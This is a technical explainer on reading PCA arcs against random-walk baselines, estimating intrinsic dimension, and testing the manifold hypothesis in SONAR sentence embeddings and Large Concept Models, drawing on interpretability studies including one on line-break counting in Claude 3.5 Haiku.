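An exact half wave and full wave would have π (3.14) and 2π (6.28) in place of 3.67 and 6.39. Because 3.67 is larger than π, the first coordinate peaks shortly before each end of the line and then turns back, which curls the tips of the horseshoe inwards. Diaconis and colleagues point out that the second coordinate is therefore not a quadratic function of the first, contrary to what people sometimes claim. A parabola only approximates the curve here.

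The order of points along a horseshoe can be real even though the bend does not represent a second variable. The House members' order mostly agreed with ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, which scores members on how often they vote for the liberal position. This agreement was informative because the method had not used the ratings. In the ARENA experiment, the author already knew the order of the slots, so an arc that recovers it shows little more than that neighbouring slots have similar embeddings.

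Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings that change smoothly over time. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that PCA produces oscillating components from smooth signals and from signals that are shifted copies of one another. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording warn that very different datasets can therefore produce similar components, which makes the components hard to interpret. The ARENA strings are also shifted copies of one another, but the PCA result depends on whether their embeddings, rather than the strings themselves, change smoothly.

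### What a random walk looks like

A random walk is a useful baseline because each point is the previous point plus a step in a random direction, unrelated to the earlier steps. If SONAR's embedding moved this way as "dog" moved along the row, each slot would add a new direction, and no general direction would correspond to "further right".

Take 20 points joined by 19 steps of length 1. In 1,024 dimensions random directions are nearly perpendicular, so assume that the steps are exactly perpendicular. Measured from the first point, the sixth point is the sum of the first five steps and the ninth point is the sum of the first eight. They have five steps in common, so their dot product is 5. Centring the full table of such dot products and finding its eigenvectors gives waves. The score of point j on component k is proportional to cos(πk(j − ½)/20), and the eigenvalue is

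λₖ = 1 / (2[1 − cos(πk/20)])

This gives λ₁ = 40.6, λ₂ = 10.2 and λ₃ = 4.6. The 19 eigenvalues sum to 66.5, so the first component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Although every step was random, the first two components trace a clean parabola when plotted and together explain 76% of the variance.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the eigenvalue formula and showed that in a long walk with many dimensions, component k's share of the variance approaches 6/(π²k²). Their simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves. The result holds for any distribution of steps, provided the steps average zero and vary in far more directions than there are steps. They were studying the smooth curves that had attracted attention in plots of a network's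 parameters during training. For the networks they trained, the spread of variance over components resembled that of a random walk with a steady drift.

*the purposeful drunkard*, a post on LessWrong, shows how the effect grows with dimension. A random walk in 5 dimensions still looks random in its first two components, but in 500 dimensions it becomes a smooth curve from one side of the plot to the other. The post's author once took such a curve as a sign that a sampling procedure was drifting in some hidden direction. The author had also seen layer-by-layer plots of a network's activations interpreted as one behaviour developing with depth and another peaking in the middle layers, though a random walk would produce both patterns.

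The permutation test that a commenter on the post suggested, which is much like parallel analysis, doesn't help here because shuffling destroys the similarity between neighbours. If the coordinates vary about equally, no component of the shuffled 20-point walk would hold more than about 7% of the variance, so the original walk, with 61%, would pass easily. The baseline has to preserve the similarity between neighbours and remove only the structure the researcher wants to demonstrate.

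The plot also distorts step lengths. In the 20-point walk, the first and last steps appear 0.11 long and the sixth appears 0.39 long, though all have length 1. If the ARENA author judged the shrinking steps from the plot, this distortion may explain part of the shrinkage. However, a random walk's plotted steps look shorter at both ends, so steps that are long at the start and short only at the end would be a real departure from that pattern.

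Another commenter warned against dismissing these curves altogether. The commenter claimed, with only a partial proof, that in systems that develop in stages, the second component tends to turn at the midpoint of the development, which may be far from the midpoint in time. By analogy, a turn at slot 6 of 20 would suggest that most of the change happens in the early slots, which would fit the shrinking steps.

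### Measuring the path in all 1,024 dimensions

A straight path, a half circle and a random walk are easy to tell apart in the full space, even though the last two both look like arcs in a plot. If zⱼ is the embedding with the word in slot j, the step from there is dⱼ = zⱼ₊₁ − zⱼ. The useful numbers are the length of each step and the cosine between one step and the next. For 20 points with equal spacing, different arrangements would give these values:

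| Arrangement | First component | Second | Third | Cosine between consecutive steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Half circle | 83% | 17% | 0% | 0.99 |
| Random walk | 61% | 15% | 7% | 0 |
| Unrelated points | 5% | 5% | 5% | −0.5 |

Consecutive steps are nearly parallel on a half circle, where the path turns by only 9.5° at each step, and perpendicular in a random walk. For unrelated points the cosine is −0.5, because the point where one step ends and the next begins enters the two steps with opposite signs. An arc rules out the first and last rows of the table. The ARENA write-up gives neither the shares of variance nor the cosines, so its arc could be anything between a half circle and a random walk.

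Another check is how the squared distance between slots grows with the gap between them. When the gap goes from one slot to four, the squared distance is multiplied by 16 on a straight line but only by 4 in a random walk. If the squared distance levels off as the gap grows, the data resemble the model of Diaconis and colleagues. In the limit of many points, the first component of that model explains about 52% of the variance and the second explains 18%, so PCA also produces an arc there, with only one underlying variable.

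Real data won't match any row exactly, and simulated walks show how large a difference from the baseline has to be. One can take the measured step lengths, give each step a random direction, run PCA, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real path has more variance in its first two components than nearly all the simulated ones, its steps are more coordinated than random ones. SONAR's embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, so it is fairer to draw the random directions from differences between real embeddings than to treat all directions alike. For distances that level off, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analyse a walk that is pulled back towards the origin:

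xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + random step

At α = 0 this is the ordinary random walk, and at α = 1 the points are independent. A researcher could choose the α that best reproduces the measured distances and then check whether the real path has structure that the fitted model doesn't reproduce.

A linear probe that predicts the slot number isn't enough to show a general code for position, because it could do so perfectly on a path with no pattern. In a walk with 19 perpendicular steps of length 1, for example, each step has a dot product of exactly 1 with the sum of all the steps, so a probe with that sum as its weights would count the steps. Success on words the probe wasn't trained on would distinguish a general code, since a random walk for "cat" would be unrelated to the one for "dog".

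### The one-slot shift vector

The ARENA author did test whether a step transfers to another word, using the decoder. The author computed the offset vector for moving "dog" from the second slot to the third:

v = z("_ _ dog _ _ _") − z("_ dog _ _ _ _")

Adding v to the embedding of "_ cat _ _ _ _" and decoding the sum gave "_ _ cat _ _ _". This is better evidence than the arc, because if the paths for "dog" and "cat" were unrelated random walks, a step from one would have no meaning when added to the other. The result also shows that the decoder uses this part of the embedding. By contrast, adding the English-to-Spanish offset left the decoded text unchanged.

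The vector stopped working when the filler token changed, so the author concluded that it was probably not useful for arbitrary text. This failure makes the success with "cat" harder to interpret. Suppose, as a simplification, that each output vector of the encoder depends only on the token and its slot, and call it g(token, slot). The embedding is the average over six tokens, so

6v = [g(dog, 3) − g(dog, 2)] − [g(filler, 3) − g(filler, 2)]

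If g were the sum of a word part and a slot part, the two brackets would be equal and v would be zero. Every ordering of the same tokens would then have the same embedding. To record order, the encoder has to combine word and slot in some way other than addition.

The second bracket doesn't involve "dog". If it is much larger than the first, v mostly reflects a filler appearing in slot 2 and disappearing from slot 3. That change would be the same for any word but different for any other filler, as the author found. The real encoder's output vectors also depend on the surrounding tokens, so this is only a sketch. But it shows that v could transfer from "dog" to "cat" without SONAR having a general direction for "one slot to the right".

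In the write-up's only example, "cat" started in the same slot as "dog" had. Adding v to "_ _ _ cat _ _" would show whether v can move a word from slot 4 to slot 5. This would probably work if the positions lie on a half circle, because neighbouring steps are nearly parallel, but it would fail if they follow a random walk. It would also help to report how often the shift works across many words, and how often a random vector of the same length moves the word.

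With the filler held fixed, at least two words share a direction that moves them from one slot to the next, and the decoder responds to it. The experiment doesn't show how SONAR stores word order in ordinary sentences.

### Character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found similar curves in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku and tested them much more thoroughly. They studied how the model determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. Because the model receives tokens, not letters, it has to calculate how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the usual width, and determine whether the next word fits.

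They rewrapped varied prose at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. For each character count from 1 to 150, they then averaged the residual stream activations after the second layer over all tokens with that count. The residual stream is the running vector that a language model keeps for each token and that every layer adds to. Unlike the ARENA design, this method averages over many different words and sentences, so their individual content largely cancels out.

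PCA on the 150 averages put 95% of the variance in six components, and the first three showed a twisting curve like a helix. This alone would be weak evidence, because 150 random steps would put about 91% of the variance in six components, according to the formula for long random walks. A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the model stores the count along a single line.

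They also show that this shape is expected. They simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a similar rippled curve. They explain the curve as a compromise. Placing 150 distinguishable counts on a straight line would require some very long vectors, while giving each count its own perpendicular direction would require 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without such long vectors or so many dimensions. One number still fixes each point, so the curve has an intrinsic dimension of one.

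To test whether the model uses this curve, the researchers deleted the leading principal components of the averages from the activations at one early layer, and compared this with deleting the same number of random directions. Deleting the components greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. This is evidence that the model uses the subspace to count, because a subspace that merely described the averages would not be expected to have such a specific effect. The researchers caution that directions found by PCA can also carry unrelated information, but argue that this is less of a concern here because the model uses the character count almost all the time.

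They then changed the count itself. In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters, so a width of 50 left room for eight more. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten with its space and full stop. For an activation a, they subtracted the average for the true count and added the average for another count c:

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this in three neighbouring early layers and on the last two tokens, setting the earlier token's count six characters lower to keep the two counts consistent. Changing the count altered the model's choice between a line break and the next word, even when they restricted the change to the six-dimensional subspace.

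The ARENA shift is the same kind of edit, but it uses one pair of strings instead of averages over a large dataset. The Anthropic experiment also varied c over a range of values, so it tested positions along the whole curve rather than just one step.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that the model has a second curve, for line width, and that certain attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) rotate one curve relative to the other. Each character count then lines up with a slightly larger width, so these heads respond strongly when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and their combined output gives a precise estimate of the characters remaining.

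The researchers tested a prediction of this account using "@@", which marks a position in files that list changes to program code. Some of the heads involved in counting also respond to this string. Inserting it into the aluminum prompt drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they inserted reduced the probability of a line break only moderately. The few that had a large effect were mostly separators or related to code.

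One could adapt their averaging method to SONAR by placing "dog" in each slot among many different fillers, averaging the embeddings for each slot, and using the difference between two averages as the shift vector. Averaging would cancel much of what is specific to any one filler. To test the vector, one would add it to the embeddings of strings whose fillers weren't in the averages, decode the results, and count how often the word moves by one slot and nothing else changes.

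Even a positive result might not apply to ordinary text. Line breaking is common in language models' training data, and Gurnee and colleagues think this may be why the mechanism was so clear. Rows of underscores are presumably rare in SONAR's training data. In a normal sentence, the encoder could record that the dog bit the man without recording that "dog" was the second word, and the decoder could still put the words in the right order.

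## Testing whether sentences lie on a curved surface of lower dimension

The character-count curve that Gurnee and colleagues found extends over six principal components, but one number is enough to locate any point on it. The manifold hypothesis is a similar claim about everything a model embeds. If it holds for SONAR, the embeddings of real text lie on or near a surface that looks flat up close and has the same dimension d everywhere, with d far below 1,024.

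The claim that sentences lie on a curved surface of lower dimension is trivially true unless it also limits how sharply the surface bends. There are finitely many sentences below a given length, and a one-dimensional curve can pass through any finite set of points if it twists enough. *Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) describes the possible sentences in SONAR space as a cloud of points rather than a continuous distribution. A useful version of the hypothesis therefore adds that the surface bends little over the distance between neighbouring sentences.

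### Coordinates, principal components and intrinsic dimension

"Dimension" can mean the number of coordinates in the space, the number of principal components needed to describe the data, or the intrinsic dimension d. Each point on a circle in SONAR's space has 1,024 coordinates. PCA needs two components to describe the circle, but its intrinsic dimension is one because a single angle t determines each point.

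The gap between the last two numbers can be much larger. Take the closed curve

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos kt, sin kt)

The angle t still determines every point, so the intrinsic dimension is one. But the 2k coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of ½, so PCA finds 2k components with equal variance. With k = 512, the PCA spectrum is flat across all 1,024 dimensions, just as it would be for ideal noise.

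| Data in SONAR's space | Coordinates | PCA components needed | Intrinsic dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | 1,024 | 2 | 1 |
| Closed curve with k frequencies | 1,024 | 2k | 1 |
| Flat 50-dimensional cloud | 1,024 | 50 | 50 |

The effective rank of 197 that Landau and colleagues reported for SONAR is therefore compatible with an intrinsic dimension of 10 or of 150.

A sample can be too small to reveal the curve. If 600 points are equally spaced along the curve with 512 frequencies, neighbouring points have a cosine similarity of −0.15, and their distances give no sign of a curve.

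### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Doubling the radius around a point takes in twice as many neighbours on a line, four times as many on a plane, and 2ᵈ times as many on a d-dimensional surface. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the TwoNN estimator, which uses this growth to estimate dimension from only the two nearest neighbours of each point.

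1. For each embedding, find the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest.
2. Compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁.
3. Divide the number of points N by the sum of the logarithms: d ≈ N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N).

To see why this works, suppose the density of points is constant around a given embedding. If the second neighbour is at distance r₂, the first is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of that radius. The probability that it lies within r₂/m of the embedding is the fraction of the ball's volume within that distance, (1/m)ᵈ. So μ exceeds m with probability m⁻ᵈ, and the mean of ln μ is therefore 1/d.

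The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first in one dimension, but only 3.5% farther in twenty. For example, if five points have distance ratios of 1.02, 1.05, 1.03, 1.10 and 1.01, the logarithms sum to 0.203, so the estimated dimension is 5/0.203, or about 25. The sampling error for N points is roughly 1/√N of the estimate, or about 45% for five points and 4% for 600.

In Python, with one embedding per row of Z:

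```
dist, _ = NearestNeighbors(n_neighbors=3).fit(Z).kneighbors(Z)
mu = dist[:, 2] / dist[:, 1]
d = len(mu) / np.log(mu).sum()
```

Column 0 holds each point's distance to itself. Facco and colleagues use a slightly different last step. They sort the ratios, plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, where F is the share of ratios up to μ, then fit a line through the origin and take its slope.

### What distorts the estimate

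Exact duplicates make r₁ zero, so the formula fails. Near-duplicates are worse because the formula still returns a plausible number. Suppose 600 sentences have a true dimension of 20, so the logarithms sum to about 30. Now suppose 20 of the sentences form ten near-identical pairs, with each sentence a hundred times closer to its partner than to its next nearest neighbor. Each of the 20 then contributes ln 100, or 4.6, which raises the sum to 121 and lowers the estimate to 5.

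Facco and colleagues guard against extreme ratios by leaving the largest 10% out of their line fit. On a heavy-tailed dataset with a true dimension of 20, this changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16. Leaving the same ratios out of the simple formula makes its estimate about a third too high.

Translations cause the same problem on a larger scale. In the ARENA sample, a sentence's nearest neighbour is probably often its own translation. If every translation were five times closer than the next-nearest sentence, each ln μ would be 1.6 and the estimated dimension would be 0.6, however the sentences were otherwise arranged. Estimating the dimension separately for each language is safer.

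Small samples are a problem because even the nearest neighbour may be far away. Its typical distance shrinks only as N^(−1/d), so in 20 dimensions a thousand times more sentences bring it 29% closer. Over such distances the surface may bend and the density may change, which violates the assumption behind the formula.

Noise usually raises the estimated dimension, and collecting more data can make this worse. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 directions. The estimate was 2 when they used about 1,000 of the points, but it rose when they used more, because neighbouring points were then so close together that the noise mattered. They therefore recommend repeating the calculation on random subsamples of different sizes and looking for a plateau in the estimate. On 1,032 images of handwritten 2s, each with 784 pixels, they found a plateau at 13.4 for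 subsamples of 300 to 500 images.

A sample that mixes topics or text types yields a single estimate for regions that may have different dimensions. If half the sentences come from a region of dimension 5 and half from a region of dimension 40, the average of ln μ is (1/5 + 1/40)/2, and the estimated dimension is about 9, which describes neither region. Estimating the dimension separately for each topic or text type would reveal the difference.

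### Published estimates for sentence embeddings

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, applied TwoNN to 10,000 texts from English Wikipedia. Many of the models they tested take both a text and an instruction specifying what the embedding is for.

| Model | Coordinates | Clustering instruction | Classification | Search query | Sentence similarity |
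| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gte-Qwen2 | 3,584 | 10.8 | 22.0 | 31.9 | 38.5 |
| E5-mistral | 4,096 | 13.0 | 22.3 | 51.4 | 34.1 |
| SFR-2 | 4,096 | 16.3 | 37.0 | 81.4 | 41.7 |
| mE5-large-instruct | 1,024 | 17.3 | 21.9 | 36.6 | 35.0 |

All these estimates are far below the number of coordinates. But SFR-2's estimate rises fivefold when only the instruction changes, so it reflects the model and its instruction rather than the English language. The larger estimates are also less certain because Facco and colleagues tested their method only up to dimension 20.

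An embedding may need more coordinates than its intrinsic dimension to work well. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that keeping only 512 of gte-Qwen2's 3,584 coordinates lowered its score on search tasks by about 1.5 points, though the estimated intrinsic dimension was only 32 to 36.

The estimated dimension also depends on which texts are embedded. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) used GPT-2 to write 3,000 variations of a medical text and embedded them with a 768-dimensional sentence encoder. The estimated dimension was around 20 even at higher temperatures, which make a generator's word choices more random. With Llama 3.2 1B as the generator, it ranged from 4 to 32 as the temperature rose from 0.6 to 1.4. The encoder was the same throughout, so much of the difference came from how varied the generated texts were.

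Nobody appears to have published an estimate for SONAR. A first attempt could use several thousand distinct natural sentences in one language and report the subsampling curve for each source separately.

### Evidence against the hypothesis in token embeddings

TwoNN returns a number whether or not the data lie on a manifold, so a low estimate can't confirm that they do. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests this directly on the vectors that language models look up for each token before their first layer. For each token, the researchers counted the other tokens within a distance r and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a gently curved surface, this gives a straight line whose slope is the surface's dimension. A significant change of slope is evidence against such a surface around that token.

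The test showed violations at 68 tokens in GPT-2, 33 in Llemma 7B, 40 in Mistral 7B and 54 in Pythia 6.9B. That is only about 0.1% of each vocabulary, but a manifold has to be regular everywhere, so a few well-established exceptions are enough to rule one out. Finding no violation at the other tokens doesn't prove that the space is regular there. The dimension also varied widely from token to token, so an average is a poor guide to the dimension at any particular token. In Mistral, measured at small distances, the dimension had a median of 48, with a quarter of the values at or below 9 and a quarter at or above 220.

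Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the test is valid only at distances below the surface's "reach", which is small when the surface bends sharply or nearly touches itself. They judged the reach by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than they judged, the tokens could still lie on a manifold, but one too sharply curved to be of much use for interpretation.

Other studies of token vectors are more favourable to the hypothesis. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) estimated a dimension of 10 to 30 for three sets of 300-dimensional word vectors, well below its estimates for random vectors of the same size. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) ran PCA on each token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted the components needed for 95% of the variance. It took the low counts to suggest a lower-dimensional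 manifold. The paper notes that the counts depend on the number of neighbours and the 95% threshold, but it doesn't test whether the dimension is the same everywhere. Both sets of findings can be true, since data can have a low dimension in most places without forming a manifold.

It is still unclear whether sentence embeddings lie on a curved surface of lower dimension. Robinson and colleagues suggest that some irregularities come from words with several meanings, such as "monitor". A sentence usually makes clear which meaning applies, so sentence embeddings may have fewer of these irregularities. Robinson and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, context doesn't remove the irregularities from a language model's output, but their proof covers sequences of token vectors, not an encoder that averages them into one vector. Their test works on any set of points, so someone could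 run it on SONAR embeddings.

### Walking from one sentence to another

A text autoencoder allows a test that needs no estimate of dimension. Take the embeddings a and b of two sentences and move between them in a straight line:

z(t) = (1 − t)a + tb, for t = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1

Decode each point and record whether the text is fluent, which parts of its meaning come from each sentence, and how far the vector moves when the text goes back through the encoder:

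‖encode(decode(z(t))) − z(t)‖

The baseline is the same distance measured for ordinary sentences from the same source. If the embeddings filled a flat region without gaps, the intermediate points would decode to intermediate sentences and the distance would stay near the baseline. If the embeddings lay on a curved surface, the line between two of them would leave the surface, as a chord leaves a circle.

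A good pair of sentences for this test might be "The museum opens at nine" and "The museum opens at eleven". If the midpoint of the line between their embeddings decodes as "ten", the space may represent time in a graded way. If the text stays at "nine" and then jumps to "eleven", the decoder is probably assigning each point to one of the two sentences. Pairs on unrelated subjects would show what the decoder produces when no sensible intermediate sentence exists. A sentence and its translation would be a poor pair because SONAR's decoder trained on points along the line between them. Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of the text decoded along such lines in SONAR's space.

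The decoder can write a fluent sentence from a vector that no sentence encodes to, so fluent output doesn't prove that a point lies where real sentences lie. Barrault and colleagues note that the decoder may in effect shift such a vector to the nearest plausible embedding. The re-encoding distance detects this shift. If the distance is small, z(t) is close to the embedding of some text, though that text may be nonsense. A large distance can mean that the point was off the surface or that the decoder made a mistake, so the baseline is needed.

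Measuring the distance from z(t) to the nearest embedding in a large collection can mislead. Suppose the embeddings form a featureless cloud with total variance V. Two random embeddings have an average squared distance of 2V, while the midpoint between them has an average squared distance of only 1.5V from any other embedding. The midpoint looks well surrounded simply because it is closer to the centre. Its squared distance from the mean is a better warning sign, because it is about V/2, compared with V for a real sentence.

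Failures are easier to see in models without a fluent decoder. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model that predicts the next image of a car in a valley. The embeddings for different positions of the car form a curve. Moving along a curve fitted to these embeddings made the car roll smoothly up and down the hill in the predicted images. Moving in a straight line between two embeddings produced garbled images, and sometimes the car jumped to another place because the line crossed a different part of the curve. In SONAR, a similar failure could go unnoticed if the decoder still produced a grammatical sentence.

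### What squared error does to a predicted sentence

Models that generate sentence embeddings provide a larger test of the same idea. In December 2024, Meta released the Large Concept Model, a transformer that reads the SONAR embeddings of the preceding sentences and predicts the embedding of the next one. SONAR's decoder then turns the prediction into text.

The simplest version, Base-LCM, was trained to minimize squared error. Suppose the sentence after "She opened the door" is either "The room was empty", with embedding a, or "Her brother was waiting", with embedding b, with equal probability. If a and b are a distance D apart, predicting either one gives a squared error of 0 half the time and D² otherwise, for an average of D²/2. Predicting the midpoint always gives D²/4. Training therefore pushes the model toward predicting the midpoint, even if no sentence has that embedding.

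Barrault and colleagues tried two ways to avoid this, using models with about 1.6 billion trainable parameters each. Their diffusion models start from random noise and remove it over 40 steps, guided by the preceding text. Different starting noise can lead to different continuations, so the model doesn't have to average them. Their quantised models build the embedding as a sum of 64 vectors, each from its own learned list of 8,192. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) later also used discrete prediction, but outside SONAR's space.

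The results below are for short everyday stories, except for the last column, which shows scores for longer stories that the models wrote after further training. "Link to context" measures how much the preceding text raises the probability GPT-2 assigns to the generated sentence.

| Model | Distance to true next sentence | Same, after decoding and re-encoding | Link to context | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
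| Base-LCM (squared error) | 0.177 | 0.237 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Diffusion, one network | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Diffusion, two networks | 0.233 | 0.231 | 1.14 | 0.94 |
| Quantised, continuous targets | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Quantised, discrete targets | 0.240 | 0.246 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Base-LCM's predictions were the closest to the true next sentence, but its text had almost no connection to the context. Decoding and re-encoding the predictions raised their average distance from 0.177 to 0.237, which eliminated this advantage. This step therefore moved the vectors by at least 0.06 on average, about a quarter of the length of a SONAR vector if the earlier estimate of 0.24 is right.

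Barrault and colleagues suggest that Base-LCM was averaging the possible continuations, and the distances support this. If plausible continuations have an average squared distance of σ² from their mean, a model that predicts the mean has an expected squared error of σ². A model that picks one plausible continuation at random has an expected squared error of 2σ², because both its choice and the true sentence differ from the mean. The averaging model's distance from the true sentence should therefore be about 1/√2, or 0.71, times the other model's. Across Meta's four test sets, Base-LCM's distance was 0.75 to 0.78 times that of the two-network diffusion model.

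This is good evidence that averages of sentence embeddings often lie away from the embeddings of real sentences, but it doesn't favour a smooth curved surface over other shapes. Separate clusters would produce the same result, and so would a plain Gaussian cloud in 1,024 dimensions, where nearly all points are about equally far from the centre.

### Fragile embeddings

Barrault and colleagues also measured how easily noise destroys the text in an embedding, which they call its fragility. They rescaled the coordinates so that all had a similar spread, and mixed each embedding x with random noise ε:

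x′ = √(1 − α) x + √α ε

The researchers mixed noise into the embeddings of 50 million text fragments at nine levels, from α = 0.1 to 0.9. They decoded the results and compared them with the originals, using BLEU and, separately, cosine similarity under a separate encoder. A fragment is fragile if its average score over the noise levels is low. At α = 0.9 the noise has about nine times the variance of the signal, so this average reflects both small steps away from a sentence and very large disturbances.

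Fragility varied widely, and longer texts were more fragile. The most fragile 5% were typically web links, references, identification codes, numbers and text that mixed languages. Short technical phrases could also be more fragile than everyday phrases of similar length. A step that is harmless for one sentence may therefore ruin another, so a walk between sentences should include several kinds of text.

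Part of this fragility comes from the decoder. When Barrault and colleagues retrained the English decoder on noisy embeddings, its output deteriorated more slowly as noise increased. Its BLEU score for reconstructing FLORES sentences without noise also rose from 79.5 to 88.0. Anyone running a decoding test on SONAR should therefore say which decoder they used, and ideally test both the original and the retrained one.

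### Training through the frozen decoder

*SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) keeps next-embedding prediction but changes the loss. The model predicts a vector ê, and the loss is the cross-entropy of the true next sentence when SONAR's frozen decoder is given ê. SONAR's translation training uses the same cross-entropy, but with the encoder's embedding instead of ê.

The gradient of this loss passes back through the decoder to the model that predicted ê, while the decoder's weights stay fixed. The loss does not measure the distance between ê and the true embedding.

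This probably helps with incompatible continuations. Even if a vector matches neither of two sentences, it can give their first words, "The" and "Her", similar probabilities. Once the decoder has written "Her", the rest of the sentence can follow from that choice.

Dragunov and colleagues trained models of several sizes on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had GPT-4o grade 512 generated continuations. These are the scores for the largest models, which have up to 900 million parameters:

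| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Coherence | Plot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary language model | 9.1 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Diffusion LCM | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Squared-error LCM | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

SONAR-LLM did much better than the other models that predict embeddings, but not as well as the ordinary language model. It did match the ordinary model on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the true next sentence, when the prompt was two sentences long (both scored 39.4). In a separate test with 1.3-billion-parameter models, it scored 18.5 for news summaries on the XSum dataset, compared with 20.2 for the ordinary model and 12.0 for diffusion.

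The large gap between SONAR-LLM and diffusion may be partly due to the test setup. In Meta's own test, the best diffusion model scored 0.97 for coherence, close to the 0.98 of a token-based model of similar size. That test used larger models, different data and a different measure of coherence.

SONAR-LLM's better text isn't evidence that its vectors lie closer to those of real sentences, since the loss doesn't require this. Its stopping rule suggests that some of them do. Generation stops when a predicted vector has a cosine similarity above 0.98 with the embedding of "End of sequence.", or after 32 sentences. Dragunov and colleagues don't report how often each condition ends generation, or the re-encoding distances needed to check whether vectors for ordinary sentences are also close.

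They also let the decoder's weights change during training. This reduced the cross-entropy loss by more than 10% but didn't significantly improve the summaries. Accuracy did rise, from 21.6% to 41%, on a task that required finding an exact number in a long text. Numbers were also among the most fragile items in Meta's noise test, so a walk between two sentences that differ only in a figure would be an especially hard test of the frozen decoder.

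## Detecting concepts that a PCA plot hides

Two groups of sentences can overlap in a PCA plot and still be separable along a direction with less variance. Grammaticality in SONAR seems to be an example. In August 2025, Samuel Nellessen reported that the embeddings of grammatical and jumbled sentences did not separate clearly in a PCA plot, but a linear probe classified them with 93% accuracy.

### Correct and incorrect text in SONAR

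Nellessen and the researcher who ran the English–Spanish experiment worked alongside each other in the final week of the ARENA programme, each for about four days. Nellessen asked whether SONAR's embeddings record that a text is correct, meaning that it follows the rules of grammar, Python, arithmetic or chess. He expected them to, because this information would narrow the decoder's possible outputs. In each domain he embedded correct and incorrect examples, plotted them with PCA and trained a logistic regression probe on the labels.

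| Domain | Incorrect examples | PCA plot | Probe accuracy on test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar | Grammatical sentences with their words jumbled | No clear separation | 93% |
| Python code | Functions with errors, such as division by zero | Clear separation | 96% |
| Addition | Sums with a random number as the answer | Separation not reported | 76% |
| Subtraction and multiplication | As for addition | Not reported | Below chance |
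| Chess legality | Random games with illegal moves added | No clear separation | Weak, but better with more illegal moves |
| Chess board state | None (the labels describe the position) | Not reported | No better than the majority baseline |

For grammar, Nellessen first compared grammatical sentences with random ones, and PCA separated them clearly. He then realised that random text isn't the same as ungrammatical text, so he jumbled the words of the grammatical sentences instead. Both groups then had the same vocabulary, and the clear separation disappeared. The English probe also classified sentences in other languages successfully, though Nellessen doesn't name the languages or give the accuracies.

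The board-state probes had to predict facts such as whether White still had a queen. The majority baseline always gives the most common answer.

The write-up doesn't give the number of examples either, so Nellessen's ranking of code above grammar is uncertain. The difference between 93% and 96% would have a standard error of 3.2 points with 100 test examples in each domain, or about 1 point with 1,000.

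### Variance and separation

PCA ranks directions by total variance, while a probe looks for one that separates the labelled groups, however little the embeddings vary along it. Suppose the two groups are equally large and follow normal distributions along some direction, with the same standard deviation σ and with means a distance Δ apart. The best boundary is halfway between the means, and its accuracy is

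accuracy = Φ(Δ / 2σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An accuracy of 93% requires Δ/2σ = 1.476, so the means have to be 2.95 standard deviations apart. The total variance along the direction is then

σ² + Δ²/4 = σ² + 2.18σ² ≈ 3.2σ²

A gap that gives 93% accuracy therefore only about triples the variance along its direction. Two directions related to topic, with standard deviations of 2σ, would each have a variance of 4σ², so PCA would use them as the plot's two axes. If jumbling a sentence doesn't change its topic, the jumbled and intact sentences would overlap completely in that plot.

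If σ² were an average share of the variance, or 1/1,024 of the total, the grammar direction's 3.2σ² would be about 0.3% of the total. In the Reddit comments that Liu and Shu analysed with other encoders, the first ten components held an average of more than 2% each.

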